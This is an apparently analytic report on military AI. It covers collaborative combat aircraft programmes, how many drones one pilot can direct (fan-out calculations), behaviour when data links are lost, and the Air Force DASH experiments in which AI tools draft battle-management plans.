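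Novel situations fall between the two. Falco coped with Banger's change of tactics in the last round, but only because Heron had noticed that weakness and trained Falco to overcome it. A wartime enemy will look for weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI in the "extreme fog and friction" of modern war. A high score in familiar situations is not enough to justify taking a decision away from people, although people also fail in unfamiliar situations, so the objection does not show that they should keep every decision.

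### What a won engagement says about a team

DARPA presented dogfighting as only part of ACE's purpose. It planned for an AI agent to handle the manoeuvring while the pilot acted as a battle manager, directing several aircraft. Banger imagined an automated wingman that took the risky head-on shot or had learned to predict what its leader would do next. In both cases, the gain is supposed to come from the pilot and software working together, which AlphaDogfight did not test.

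A team's results could differ a lot from the AI's own score. Suppose dogfights decide 5% of a fighter's engagements, and AI raises the chance of winning one from 50% to 90%. Overall success then rises by two percentage points. If handing over the flying also helps the pilot manage the other 95%, raising success there from 60% to 65%, that adds almost five points. If the pilot is instead so worried about the AI that success there falls to 57%, the loss of nearly three points outweighs the gain from dogfights. These figures are invented, but with most plausible figures the pilot's attention matters more than the AI's skill at close range.

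This makes the trust studies more relevant to the team than the scores are. The Canadian pilots' hovering hands suggest that a person can hand over the controls without freeing any attention. A pilot who stays aboard also has to endure every turn the AI makes, and an agent that wins by sustained hard turning may leave the pilot unable to manage anything. The uncrewed wingmen that the Air Force is buying avoid that physical problem because the pilot is not aboard the aircraft the AI flies.

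The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) and Lockheed Martin tested human-machine teaming in flight. A battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-flown L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemy jets, with simulated sensors and weapons. The exercise showed that a person in one aircraft can direct AI in others during a mock fight. It did not compare the result with the same mission flown by human wingmen, or by the AI without a battle manager.

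The VENOM aircraft would suit such a comparison because one switch transfers control between the pilot and the AI and changes nothing else. Pilots could carry out matched missions in both settings, with a battle-management task and some contacts that must not be shot at. The evaluators would count friendly aircraft hit and targets missed as well as fights won. They should also have the AI fly some missions with the pilot aboard only for safety, to compare the team with the software alone.

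## Collaborative combat aircraft and the pilots who direct them

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) fly themselves but take their tasks from people elsewhere, often the pilot of a nearby fighter. The US Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 of them. Pilots who direct them will also be flying and fighting in their own aircraft, so a CCA's value depends partly on how much of the pilot's attention it takes.

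### What the Air Force has ordered and flown

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as prototypes). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the companies will build at least 150 between them by the end of the decade. The price is classified, but officials say it is at or below their target of a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Growing from 150 at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032 would take almost 120 new aircraft a year.

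The U.S. Air Force has not yet chosen the software that will fly the missions, and it buys this software separately from the aircraft. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says that Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, with a choice due by summer 2027. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs. That gives the companies a reason to listen to pilots, though pilots' approval does not guarantee that the software will be effective in combat.

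F-22 pilots practised first with a stand-in, General Atomics' older MQ-20 drone. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes the first flight, over Nevada on 21 October 2025, when the pilot gave commands with a tablet. A second exercise with an F-22 and an MQ-20 took place at Edwards Air Force Base in February 2026. That month, a YFQ-42A followed commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, according to Military Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026).

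That summer both prototypes flew alongside crewed fighters, but the fighter pilots did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that a fighter pilot first did so in early October 2026. The F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software determined how to carry them out and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This was an important step, but a flight with one aircraft provides little evidence of how the same pilot would manage four.

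The programme has had one serious accident. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). General Atomics corrected the software and resumed flying in May. The fault was in basic flight control, which is usually considered the easier part of autonomy.

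### Who does what between take-off and landing

In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a February panel, Colonel Helfrich, who runs the programme, distinguishes two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and is closely tied to its safety-critical code. Mission autonomy contains the tactics that a pilot would otherwise bring to the fight. Because the layers are separate, engineers can replace the tactics without changing the flight controls. The day before the panel, a test aircraft switched from one company's mission autonomy to another's without landing.

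*Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, describes these aircraft as "battle managed" rather than flown, with different people controlling them at each stage of a flight.

| Stage | People | Software on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Maintenance staff launch it | Takes off |
| Transit | Command centres monitor where it is | Follows the route and avoids other aircraft |
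| Mission | A fighter pilot or another controller assigns tasks and limits | Chooses manoeuvres and operates the sensors |
| Attack | An authorised person decides what it may attack | Gets into position and carries out the attack |
| Landing | Air traffic controllers direct or monitor it | Lands |

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, told the panel that dozens of people might interact with one aircraft in a day. Sharing the work this way should spare fighter pilots from looking after CCAs on a long transit, but it also creates many handovers between people. As with handovers between a pilot and software, both controllers may give orders, or neither may be watching.

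Whether a fighter pilot should be the main controller is also debatable. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that a pilot can respond faster to a changing fight, while a command centre sees more of the campaign and can concentrate forces where they matter most. In its example, F-35s and their CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when a command centre learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre could send the CCAs to defend it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. The F-35 pilots might reasonably object, because they would have planned their tactics around having the CCAs with them.

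Australia has tried an arrangement between these two. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat there and first flew it in 2021. In a 2025 trial, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, directed two MQ-28s in the air and a simulated third. In December 2025 an MQ-28 shot down a target drone with a missile. According to Boeing, the E-7A operator supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the shot, while a Super Hornet fighter flying alongside it supplied the targeting data.

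The fighter crew in that test gained a wingman without having to manage it. The E-7A operator had a proper workstation and no aircraft to fly, so could devote full attention to the MQ-28. But a radar aircraft is a large target that has to stay well back from enemy missiles, and the longer link is easier to jam. The single shot was a demonstration with a known target, so it does not show which arrangement works better in combat. The American architecture would allow either arrangement, but the Air Force is starting with the F-22, which has one seat. It is also considering the F-15E and F-15EX, which have a second seat for someone who could direct the CCAs.

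The F-4 is a precedent for using a second seat. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, recalls that its designers feared one pilot could not fly the aircraft, run its powerful new radar and fire its missiles, so they added a second cockpit. By the time of the F-15, better displays and computers had made a single-seat fighter practical again. Similar improvements may eventually let one pilot direct CCAs, but the first squadrons will have to use the displays they have.

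### How many aircraft one person can direct

The number of uncrewed vehicles one person can direct effectively is called fan-out. Robotics researchers estimate it from two times. Interaction time is how long the person spends on one vehicle before moving on, including the time to work out what it is doing and give it an order. Neglect time is how long the vehicle then performs acceptably by itself. While the first vehicle is working unattended, the person can deal with as many others as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Counting the first vehicle as well,

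fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a CCA can be left alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, fan-out (the number of aircraft one pilot can direct) is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The pilot spends 15 seconds on each of the five aircraft and returns to the first after 75 seconds, when its 60 seconds alone end.

Waiting quickly reduces the number of aircraft a pilot can direct. A pilot may have to wait for a message to get through, for the software to produce a plan or for confirmation that the aircraft has interpreted an instruction correctly. If each interaction includes 15 seconds of waiting that the pilot cannot use for anything else, it takes 30 seconds in total, and fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. A slow data link can therefore leave a pilot able to direct two fewer aircraft, even if the CCAs are just as capable.

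These figures are upper limits because they assume the pilot does nothing but direct CCAs. A pilot who can spend only a fraction f of the time on them can direct roughly f times the fan-out. With half the time available, the pilot could direct two aircraft in the first example and only one in the second.

Proposed ratios of CCAs to fighters vary widely. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called the planning numbers "somewhat arbitrary", with at least two CCAs per fighter as a starting point (Janes, *Aiming high*). Defense Daily's *USAF Examining ‘Trade Space’ for Number of CCAs* reports a later planning figure of up to five. Industry studies suggested six or seven (Penney, 2022, *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*). *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) gives a range of 3:1 to 8:1 and says the Air Force's current expectation is unclear.

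Rearranging the formula gives the time each aircraft would have to operate on its own. The table assumes that every interaction takes 15 seconds.

| CCAs per pilot | Neglect time needed with the pilot's full attention | With half the pilot's attention | With half, plus 15 seconds of waiting each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 s | 45 s | 90 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 75 s | 150 s |
| 5 | 60 s | 135 s | 270 s |
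| 7 | 90 s | 195 s | 390 s |
| 8 | 105 s | 225 s | 450 s |

At 8:1, a pilot who gives the CCAs half their attention has to leave each one alone for almost four minutes. Two fighters flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close 135 kilometres in that time, which could be the whole approach to a fight. So 8:1 is plausible for aircraft that are patrolling or carrying sensors, but in close combat it would require software that can conduct most of the engagement by itself, whereas 3:1 would require much less autonomy.

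The formula also assumes that the CCAs need attention one at a time, but they may all need it at once, for example when a missile battery switches on its radar. With five aircraft and 15 seconds for each, the last would wait a minute for its instructions. A commander should probably choose the ratio for the busiest part of the mission, or let another controller take some of the aircraft when the fight begins.

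### Experiments with several vehicles

Laboratory experiments support the idea that a pilot can direct only a limited number of aircraft, though the number varies with the task. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two, while navigating, searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot improved navigation and target search, and spoken alerts also helped, because each reduced competition between tasks. With little automation, controlling a second drone was a substantial burden.

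One person can control many more vehicles when the vehicles need only occasional decisions. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect missiles in flight to new targets while handling secondary tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and situation awareness fell significantly at 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance begins to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. That threshold would reduce the fan-out of five calculated above to 3.5, or three whole aircraft, even for someone who isn't also flying a fighter.

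A single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 small drones and ground robots in a 2021 field exercise for DARPA's OFFSET programme. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from physiological sensors and found that it passed the overload threshold only about 3% of the time. The commander gave orders to groups, so one order could move dozens of vehicles. But the vehicles were slow, and the commander did not have to fly a fighter while directing them.

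The three results are compatible because the experiments measured different kinds of control. The number of separate decisions limits how many aircraft one person can direct, so a group of four CCAs that accepts one order may take little more attention than a single aircraft. But a mistaken group order sends all four to the wrong place. None of the experiments put a fighter pilot in a realistic cockpit against an enemy, so they are better evidence of how the kind of control changes the limit than of how many CCAs an F-22 pilot could direct.

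### When the data link fails

An enemy will try to jam the link between the pilot and the CCAs. Jamming would lower fan-out before it cut contact completely. Suppose each attempt to send a message has a 40% chance of getting through and each retry takes 10 seconds. A message then needs 2.5 attempts on average, so retries add an average of 15 seconds, the same delay that reduced fan-out from five to three.

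If contact fails altogether, the CCA has to follow instructions it received earlier. Penney calls for "comm-out" plans and wants CCAs to continue their mission without communications. Under the simpler rule of returning home, an enemy could remove every CCA from a battle by jamming them. Continuing is also risky, because the last order may be out of date and a CCA with no link cannot receive a warning that a rescue helicopter has entered the area.

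Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that has lost communications may engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. Updates ordered in June 2026 may have changed this wording. A CCA that senior officials had approved as a fully autonomous weapon could engage targets that no operator had selected, within the limits of that approval.

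One workable compromise is to decide in advance which tasks a CCA may carry out if it loses contact. It could go on jamming radars, acting as a decoy or manoeuvring to defend itself, and could finish an attack on a target the pilot had already approved. It would not start a new attack, and after a set time it would fly to an agreed point and try to contact another controller. The pilot would have to know these rules well enough to predict where the aircraft will be. In a crowded area, everyone else flying there would need to know them too. Jensen gave the example of a 150-aircraft strike package in which every crew has to trust the uncrewed aircraft to stay at their assigned heights.

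### Tablets, helmets and plays

TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that F-22 pilots give drones orders on a touchscreen tablet connected to an added computing module in the jet. The module makes it easier to add new software to the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that a pilot in a parked F-35 also used a tablet to direct an airborne MQ-20 over a long-range link. That test showed that the connection worked, but a pilot in a parked aircraft has much more attention to spare than one in flight.

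Engineers can change a tablet quickly and use the same one in several types of fighter, but the pilot has to look down and take a hand off the controls to use it, which is difficult in a hard turn. At 250 metres a second, the fighter travels 750 metres during a three-second glance. The pilot also has to reconcile the tablet's picture of the battle with the fighter's own displays. Penney's report argues for building CCA controls into the fighter's main software instead. This would probably be better for pilots in the long term, but every change would then have to go through that software's slower approval process.

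A helmet display could keep the pilot's eyes on the sky. BAE Systems showed a prototype called Project Intuity at the Farnborough air show in July 2026, according to *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026). The display could place a symbol where each CCA actually is, but symbols for eight CCAs, their targets and their intended paths might hide the aircraft the pilot needs to see. Voice commands leave the eyes and hands free, but they compete with radio traffic, and confirming each order adds time.

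How much each order accomplishes may matter more than the device used to give it. In play-calling, the pilot names a manoeuvre the team has rehearsed, much as a quarterback calls a play in American football, and the software assigns each aircraft its part. For example, "screen left" might send two aircraft ahead on that side with their radars on while a third stays silent behind them. If a play cuts interaction time from 15 seconds to 5 and neglect time (how long an aircraft can operate unattended) stays at 60 seconds, fan-out (the estimated number of aircraft one pilot can direct) rises from 5 to 13.

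Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots and could call plays, steer the robots point by point, or do both. Participants did best when they had both options, though their workload was slightly higher. This flexibility improved performance with four robots but not with eight, apparently because players no longer had time to use it. If the same applies in a cockpit, a pilot with two or three CCAs could adjust a play to fit the situation, while a pilot with eight would mostly have to accept the standard version.

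The Air Force found something similar while designing its tablet display. Helfrich told the February panel that pilots in early simulations wanted all the information and control over every detail. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times, they asked for less information and gave the software plays to run. He saw this as growing trust, and it probably was, but it was also a response to workload, because the change was greatest when the pilots had demanding tasks of their own. Pilots who remove information in a simulator where the software works well may need it when the software fails.

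### Cropsey's warning about data

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey told a simulation and training conference on 1 December 2026 that pilots' mental workload was already "literally overwhelming" their ability to do everything the Air Force needs. Each collaborative combat aircraft adds its own sensors to those of the fighter, and Cropsey warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

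His view carries weight because he is a senior acquisition officer and has reason to want the programme to succeed. It also matches what Jensen told the February panel, that the mental burden of managing the extra aircraft was "quite high" so far. Jensen expected the burden to fall as the autonomy improved. The fan-out formula supports him to the extent that better software lengthens neglect time, but more capable aircraft may also collect more data, and commanders may be tempted to assign more of them to each pilot.

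Cropsey's remedy is an interface that hides complexity, as a phone does. Jensen used the same comparison when asked whether pilots would need a manual for the tablet. A phone is a good model for giving orders but a weaker one for judging a battle, because its user rarely has to question the map. To reduce thousands of sensor reports to a few simple choices, the software must decide what to hide from the pilot. It might fuse reports from four CCAs into one hostile symbol without showing that three of them copied their identification from the fourth. The pilot could then take one identification for four, a mistake much like the one the Patriot batteries made over the F/A-18.

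A better display would keep the main picture simple but show how many independent sources support an identification, and let the pilot open the details when there is time. It could also help if the software took over tasks when the pilot's workload rises, as Pilot's Associate and its successors were meant to do. Neither measure removes the need to limit the number of aircraft each pilot directs. Cropsey said that people fighting at this scale and pace would need "a relatively simple set of decisions", and the most direct way to simplify a pilot's decisions is to give some of them to another controller.

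### Designing how the team behaves

Penney, a former F-16 pilot, argued in 2022 that engineers were focusing on removing the pilot from the aircraft and neglecting how it would work with pilots elsewhere. She wanted experienced pilots involved from the start, with human formations as the model. A wingman knows when to speak and what the leader will probably do next. In her view, developers cannot add such habits after the aircraft enters service, because the habits affect everything else the software does.

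The Air Force has since adopted much of this. Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit, formed at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025, brings fighter and drone pilots together with the software companies almost daily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that the unit planned to test its ideas on the real aircraft from the summer of 2026 and to take them to major exercises as soon as possible. Jensen compares the software to a student pilot who has to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before learning anything harder.

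Modeling CCA formations on those of crewed aircraft may limit how CCAs are used, however. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, warned the panel against treating a CCA as another fighter in a standard formation. A CCA does not tire, and a commander can risk it in ways that would be unacceptable with a crew aboard. A standard formation is useful when a pilot has to predict what the aircraft will do next, but less useful for deciding where it should fly or what risks it should take.

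Formation pilots also learn from the debrief, where a leader can keep asking a wingman why they did something until the cause of a mistake is clear. In early trials of mission autonomy, software engineers searched the code for the cause, which was far too slow. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool that combines flight data with pre-mission information so that pilots can ask about what happened. Jensen hopes eventually to ask a language model for the software's reasons. Like explanations in the cockpit, those reasons would have to come from a record of the actual calculation.

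A Brazilian proposal tries to measure whether a wingman's flying feels natural to the people beside it. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, adapt ideas from robots that move among pedestrians. Three of their five measures concern the smoothness of the wingman's path. With p(t) as its position at time t and T as the length of the flight, the scores are

Mₙ = (1/T) Σ (dⁿp/dtⁿ)², for n = 1, 2 and 3.

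These are the averages of squared velocity, squared acceleration and squared jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A designer would compare them with the levels typical of human pilots in the same type of aircraft. The other two measures, which concern comfort, are the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the number of moments when they are closer than half a nautical mile or on course to collide within a set time.

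Averages can hide what a pilot would notice. A wingman that accelerates at 5 metres per second squared throughout a 100-second flight scores 25 on the second measure, the same as one that flies steadily for 99 seconds and then accelerates at 50 metres per second squared for one second. The jerk score should distinguish the two flights, which is a reason to keep all three measures. The distance rule seems to need more work, because fighters often deliberately fly much closer together than half a nautical mile (926 metres).

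Dantas and colleagues planned to have military pilots fly simulated patrols with such a wingman and to compare the scores with questionnaires about naturalness and comfort. They published the proposal without results, so it is not yet clear whether the measures match what pilots feel. The idea has some support, because the Canadian test crews distrusted sudden movements even when they were safe. But natural flying is a disadvantage if it gives up the precise, aggressive manoeuvres that helped AI win simulated dogfights. The measures would make most sense for joining a formation, refuelling and flying home, when unexpected manoeuvres bring no advantage.

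### What the wargames assume

The Mitchell Institute, a Washington research group where Penney works, has made much of the public case for CCAs. It argues that the Air Force is too small to fight China over the distances of the Pacific, and cannot buy enough crewed fighters or train enough pilots to fix this. CCAs, it says, would add numbers, draw enemy fire and keep experienced pilots alive. In a wargame the institute held in 2023, three teams of specialists planned an air campaign to defend Taiwan in 2030. They tended to choose large numbers of cheaper CCAs and sent many ahead of the crewed aircraft to jam, act as decoys and provoke enemy defences into revealing themselves.

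The game is useful evidence of how experienced planners would use such aircraft. It cannot show that the aircraft would work, because the organisers set their abilities before play began. A CCA that can find a target and follow an order under jamming in the game might not be able to do so in combat. The players also did not have to direct several aircraft from a cockpit under fire. There is a similar problem with CSIS's suggestion that ten fighters with 100 CCAs would be even more effective, a higher ratio than any proposed above. To its credit, CSIS calls for more studies and wargames on who should control the aircraft.

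The institute's backing is a reason to read its work carefully, because it belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for air power and has defence companies among its corporate members. Penney worked in the defence industry before joining the institute, and the estimate of six or seven CCAs per fighter came from industry studies. The institute says it does not advocate particular companies or their products. Its 2022 report also openly criticised the programme, and quoted an Air Force operator who thought that, as something to take to war, CCAs were "not much farther along than PowerPoint". That judgement is now out of date, since both designs are flying and in production, but the doubts about teaming have lasted longer.

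Cost is the easiest assumption to test. CSIS argues that an F-35 with two armed CCAs would probably shoot down more aircraft than an F-35 alone. It probably would, but it would also cost more, so the fairer comparison is with other things the money could buy. At a third of the price each, three CCAs cost as much as a second F-35. Let each CCA be worth v of an F-35 in combat, and let s be the share of effectiveness the pilot keeps while directing them. The mixed team is better than two F-35s when

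s + 3v > 2.

If directing the CCAs doesn't reduce the pilot's own effectiveness (s = 1), each CCA has to be worth more than a third of an F-35. If it reduces the pilot's effectiveness by a fifth (s = 0.8), each has to be worth more than 40% of an F-35. The calculation leaves out the training and safety of the second F-35's pilot, which favour CCAs, and the aircraft's operating costs, which could favour either option. It still shows that any estimate of benefit should include the pilot's workload.

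Penney also suggests using CCAs as "missile sinks" to absorb enemy fire and impose costs on the enemy. Whether a $30 million CCA is worth losing this way depends on what the missile would otherwise have hit. If an enemy missile costs $2 million, a CCA would have to absorb fifteen to make the exchange even. But if the missile was heading for a $90 million F-35, losing the CCA is worthwhile on price alone when the missile had more than a one in three chance of destroying the fighter. A lower chance would be enough once the pilot's life is included. A decoy might do the same job for far less.

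Penney argues that commanders can accept losing CCAs, even in large numbers, provided the Air Force buys enough of them. If 500 CCAs each flew once a day and 5% failed to return from each flight, the Air Force would lose 25 on the first day and half the fleet in two weeks. Factories building 120 a year would replace one every three days. Penney also argues that each replacement arrives with the same skill as the aircraft it replaces. This is less of an advantage if the enemy finds a way to fool the software, because the replacement would have the same weakness until engineers fixed it.

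Distance may be a harder constraint than either. Penney puts the flight from Guam to Taiwan at four hours, and the Air Force gives its first CCAs a combat radius of just over 700 nautical miles, about half the distance between the two islands. They would need to refuel in the air or fly from bases closer to China, within reach of many more missiles. The Mitchell Institute has since taken up this problem, and Autonomy Global's *Logistics While Under Attack* reports the institute's view that the true test of CCAs will be whether the Air Force can supply and repair them under fire. Helfrich says CCAs will not have to use the same airfields as crewed fighters, which would spread the risk, but every extra airfield needs fuel, weapons and people to launch the aircraft.

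## The DASH experiments with AI for battle managers

A fighter pilot with too many uncrewed aircraft to direct can hand some to a battle manager, but only if the battle manager has attention to spare. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing whether AI can free up some of that attention by drafting options and plans, in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The results look dramatic, with software producing in seconds what staff need a quarter of an hour to write.

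### One decision at a time

Each of the first three sprints focused on one small part of a battle manager's job, taken from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each consisting of a specific choice and the information needed to make it. Thirteen belong to battle management, and the sprints have mostly dealt with three of them.

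"Perceive actionable entity" means deciding what, if anything, to do about an object or event, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. "Match effectors" means choosing the aircraft, weapon or other capability to use. "Generate battle courses of action" means building a full plan around that choice.

Suppose an enemy warship is approaching a disabled US Navy vessel. The first tool might list attacking the warship, jamming its radar or towing the vessel away as options. The second might rank ways to carry out the attack, placing a bomber with anti-ship missiles above a submarine farther away. The third might add a tanker for the bomber, fighters to escort it and a time for them all to arrive. The battle manager chooses from these options, then often has to take the choice to a commander with authority over the forces involved.

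During a sprint, developers first watch crews work through a simulated battle without AI. They then build a tool and revise it as the crews try it, and the organisers compare the crews' performance with and without it. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the events in Las Vegas. Because the site is unclassified, companies can bring new software without waiting months for security approval, but the crews have to use stand-ins for their real networks and weapons data.

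| Event | What the tools received | What they produced | What they left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | A simulated battle, with rules of engagement and time limits | Possible actions for each object or event | Choosing an action |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Orders to deal with identified targets, and data on available forces | A ranked list of weapons, often with reasons | Catching errors and choosing a weapon |
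| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and problems to solve | Full courses of action | Finishing the plan and deciding |
| MASH, May 2026 | Similar problems, passed through three linked tools | Actions, ranked capabilities and full plans | Testing the logic and choosing |
| DASH, July 2026 | Scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed | Recommended actions and courses of action | Weighing trade-offs and deciding |

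The Air Force had tried the format in a one-week sprint in September 2024. The organisers judged the tools partly on completeness, meaning whether they considered every physically possible and tactically sound option. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but added that his team did not yet have good enough data for a final verdict (Deb Henley, in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*). Henley, who has written most of the official reports on the series, works in public affairs for the wing that includes the host squadron.

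### The first two rounds

In DASH 1, US and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one using prototypes from four companies and a military coding team. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, and generated three times as many valid solutions. Only the sevenfold figure describes people and software working together, since the other two describe the software's output, which is useful only if the crew can act on it.

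The order of the runs also makes it harder to isolate the tools' effect, because the crews worked without the tools first and had practised on a similar battle before they used them. If practice alone would have cut a 70-second decision to 49 seconds, and the team with the tools took 10 seconds, the tools would account for a fivefold improvement and practice for the rest. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold change, but the organisers could have removed the doubt by having half the crews start with the tools.

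DASH 2 involved six companies and a military team. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the event, describes 45-minute practice runs. When a new order arrived, the tool copied it and ranked the available weapons by suitability. A battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said he would automatically think of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft for some searches, when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. Helping battle managers consider such alternatives may matter more than speed, but none of the published figures measures this benefit.

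The figures that the Air Force did publish for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile.

| Who gave the figure | People alone | Software or team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major General Robert Claude, on time | 16 minutes | About 8 seconds | 120 |
| Claude, on number of plans | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Colonel John Ohlund, on speed of recommendations | Not stated | Not stated | 16 |
| Ohlund, on number of solutions | Not stated | Not stated | 30 |
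| A participant and the official account, on time | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds | More than 60 |

Claude was the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the sprint, and Ohlund was the team's director. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) multiplies Claude's two ratios to get a 400-fold speed-up. The figures may come from different tools and problems, or may have been timed between different start and end points. For example, a 16-minute task done sixteen times faster takes one minute, which could be eight seconds of computing and 52 seconds in which a person reads the options and picks one. That split is a guess, but a crew under attack needs to know how long it takes to reach a decision, and the eight seconds would cover only producing the list of options.

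Accounts of the software's accuracy also differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) called it "on par with human performance". Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, Claude described software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud that would hide the target (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

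Both statements can be true, because people make planning mistakes too. But at the same error rate, a machine that writes more plans also produces more bad ones. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid. If that rate applied to both staff and machines, three plans written by staff would include about one bad one, ten machine plans would include three, and 6,000 would include 1,800. Staff also know where they were unsure when writing a plan, whereas a machine's bad plan may look just like its good ones.

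### The time it takes to check 6,000 proposals

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At 10 seconds per solution, reviewing 6,000 would take 16.7 hours. Reviewing the average of about 300 for a single problem would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write three plans from scratch.

Ten seconds is probably too short for a useful check. To catch the infrared error, an operator has to read which weapon the software chose, remember how it finds its target and look up the weather there. Let g be the time the software takes to produce its plans, c the time to check one plan, and p the share of plans that are sound. If an operator checks plans one after another until a sound one turns up, the average time is

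g + c / p.

The results for g = 8 seconds (Claude's time) and p = 70% can be compared with handwritten plans, which took 320 seconds each (three in 16 minutes).

| Time to check one plan | Average time to a sound plan | Compared with writing one by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22 seconds | 14 times as fast |
| 1 minute | 94 seconds | 3.4 times as fast |
| 3 minutes | 265 seconds | 1.2 times as fast |
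| 5 minutes | 437 seconds | Slower |

The comparison slightly understates the software's advantage because handwritten plans need checking too. The 70% may not apply to the tool that Claude described, and the formula assumes that the operator catches every flaw. Even so, it shows that most of the speed-up depends on how quickly people can check plans. Faster software would barely help, since reducing the computing time from eight seconds to one would save only seven seconds in every row.

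The obvious remedy is to show fewer proposals. An operator who receives three for each of 20 problems has 60 to review, which takes ten minutes at 10 seconds each or an hour at a minute each. If 70% of proposals are sound and the errors are independent, all three proposals for a problem will be bad only 2.7% of the time.

The errors in DASH 2 were probably not independent. Ohlund said a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its validity from about 70% to more than 90%, so about two-thirds of its errors had the same cause. A fault that spoils the first plan for a problem may well spoil the second and third. In the extreme case, if the plans for each problem were either all sound or all bad, the operator would have no usable plan for six of the 20 problems, however many plans the software offered.

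### How a ranked list makes choices

When a tool ranks thousands of options and shows only the best few, the operator is still in the loop but makes less of the decision. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the tool from level 2 to level 3, or to level 4 if the display recommends a single option.

The DASH 2 tools ranked their proposals according to the commander's intent and the changing situation. To do that, somebody has to turn the intent into numbers. Suppose a crewed fighter has a 90% chance of destroying a target and a 5% chance of being shot down, while a cruise missile has a 75% chance of destroying it and puts no crew at risk. The software might score each option as

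chance of success − k × chance of losing a crew,

where k is how many times worse it is to lose a crew than to miss the target. The fighter then ranks first if 0.90 − 0.05k is more than 0.75, which means if k is less than 3. A developer who sets k at 2 puts the fighter at the top. A commander who thinks losing a crew is five times as bad as missing this target would want the missile.

The commander can still choose the missile if the display shows both options with their chances of success and loss, but if it shows only the top-ranked one, the developer has in effect decided how much risk the crew should take. The Air Force's 2025 doctrine note calls for more human judgement where a task tolerates less error. For a tool like this, that would mean commanders setting the weights before the battle as well as choosing from the list during it.

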